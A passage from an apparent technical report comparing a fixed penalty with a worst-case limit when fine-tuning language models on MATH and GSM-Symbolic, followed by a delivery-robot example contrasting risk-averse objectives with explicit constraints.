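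With an ordinary average, a student can offset one very unlikely step with many predictable ones. In a 500-word answer, a single word could use up the whole allowance of 500d. Under the worst-case rule, the tenth word can use at most 10d, but the five-hundredth can still use 500d if every earlier word was almost certain. The rule therefore limits early mistakes more tightly than late ones.

The experiments used five penalty weights, from 0.001 to 10, and three limits. The table compares results, in per cent, for a penalty weight of 0.01 and for the loosest limit. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The last column shows how often answers stayed within a limit of −ln(1/2), which is stricter than the limit used in training.

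| Student and test | Method | Correct answer | Sound reasoning | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on MATH | Fixed penalty | 32.9 | 29.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen on MATH | Worst-case limit | 34.9 | 30.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama on MATH | Fixed penalty | 17.9 | 12.5 | 59.6 |
| Llama on MATH | Worst-case limit | 20.5 | 14.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen on GSM-Symbolic | Fixed penalty | 70.7 | 61.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen on GSM-Symbolic | Worst-case limit | 76.1 | 65.8 | 83.9 |

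A penalty weight of 0.001 gave more correct answers than 0.01 on all three tests but stayed within the limit much less often, and never on GSM-Symbolic. The advantage of the limit is modest on MATH and clearer on GSM-Symbolic. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for it here than in the driving test, because the search over settings was wider for the penalty than for the limit. When the judge compared answers side by side, the fixed penalty of 0.01 had a higher win rate than the limit for Qwen on MATH, at 67.7 per cent against 56.2, but a lower one for Llama, at 40.5 per cent against 63.5.

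The result is hard to interpret because the methods differ in two ways. One penalises an average, while the other sets a limit on the worst point in an answer. The second method also relies on a large penalty to enforce its limit, so the gain may come from targeting the worst point rather than from setting a limit. Testing either a fixed penalty on the worst point or an adaptive multiplier on the average would help to separate the two explanations.

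Nearly all answers stayed within the limit in training, but far fewer did on new problems. A stricter limit did not always help. On GSM-Symbolic, the student trained with a limit of −ln(1/2) stayed within it on only 60.4 per cent of answers, fewer than the student trained with the looser limit.

### Risk-sensitive and logical objectives

None of these experiments compares a variance penalty, an exponential utility or a reward based on a logical formula with an explicit constraint on the same task. None fine-tunes a language model with a risk-averse objective such as CVaR. The earlier experiments with Gini deviation and exponential utility compared risk-averse objectives with one another and measured exposure to noise. They do not show how many accidents these objectives prevent per point of reward lost, compared with an explicit constraint.

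The delivery robot example suggests that a fair test would have to account for how the choice of measure affects the ranking. A crash penalty of 500, a variance penalty with λ = 10, an exponential utility with β = 1 and the formula "deliver, and never crash" all send the robot down the long route, where it crashes once per 1,000 trips and earns 5.994 points a trip. With the constraint, it crashes 5 times per 1,000 trips and earns 7.73 points a trip. The constraint would therefore rank last in a test that counted only crashes, but first in one that measured reward within the owner's limit.

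The choice of numbers matters just as much. The robot with the penalty of 500 returned to the short route when deliveries on that route paid more, or when the road was repaired. The other three robots would have stayed on the long route, and so would the first robot if its penalty had been 1,000.
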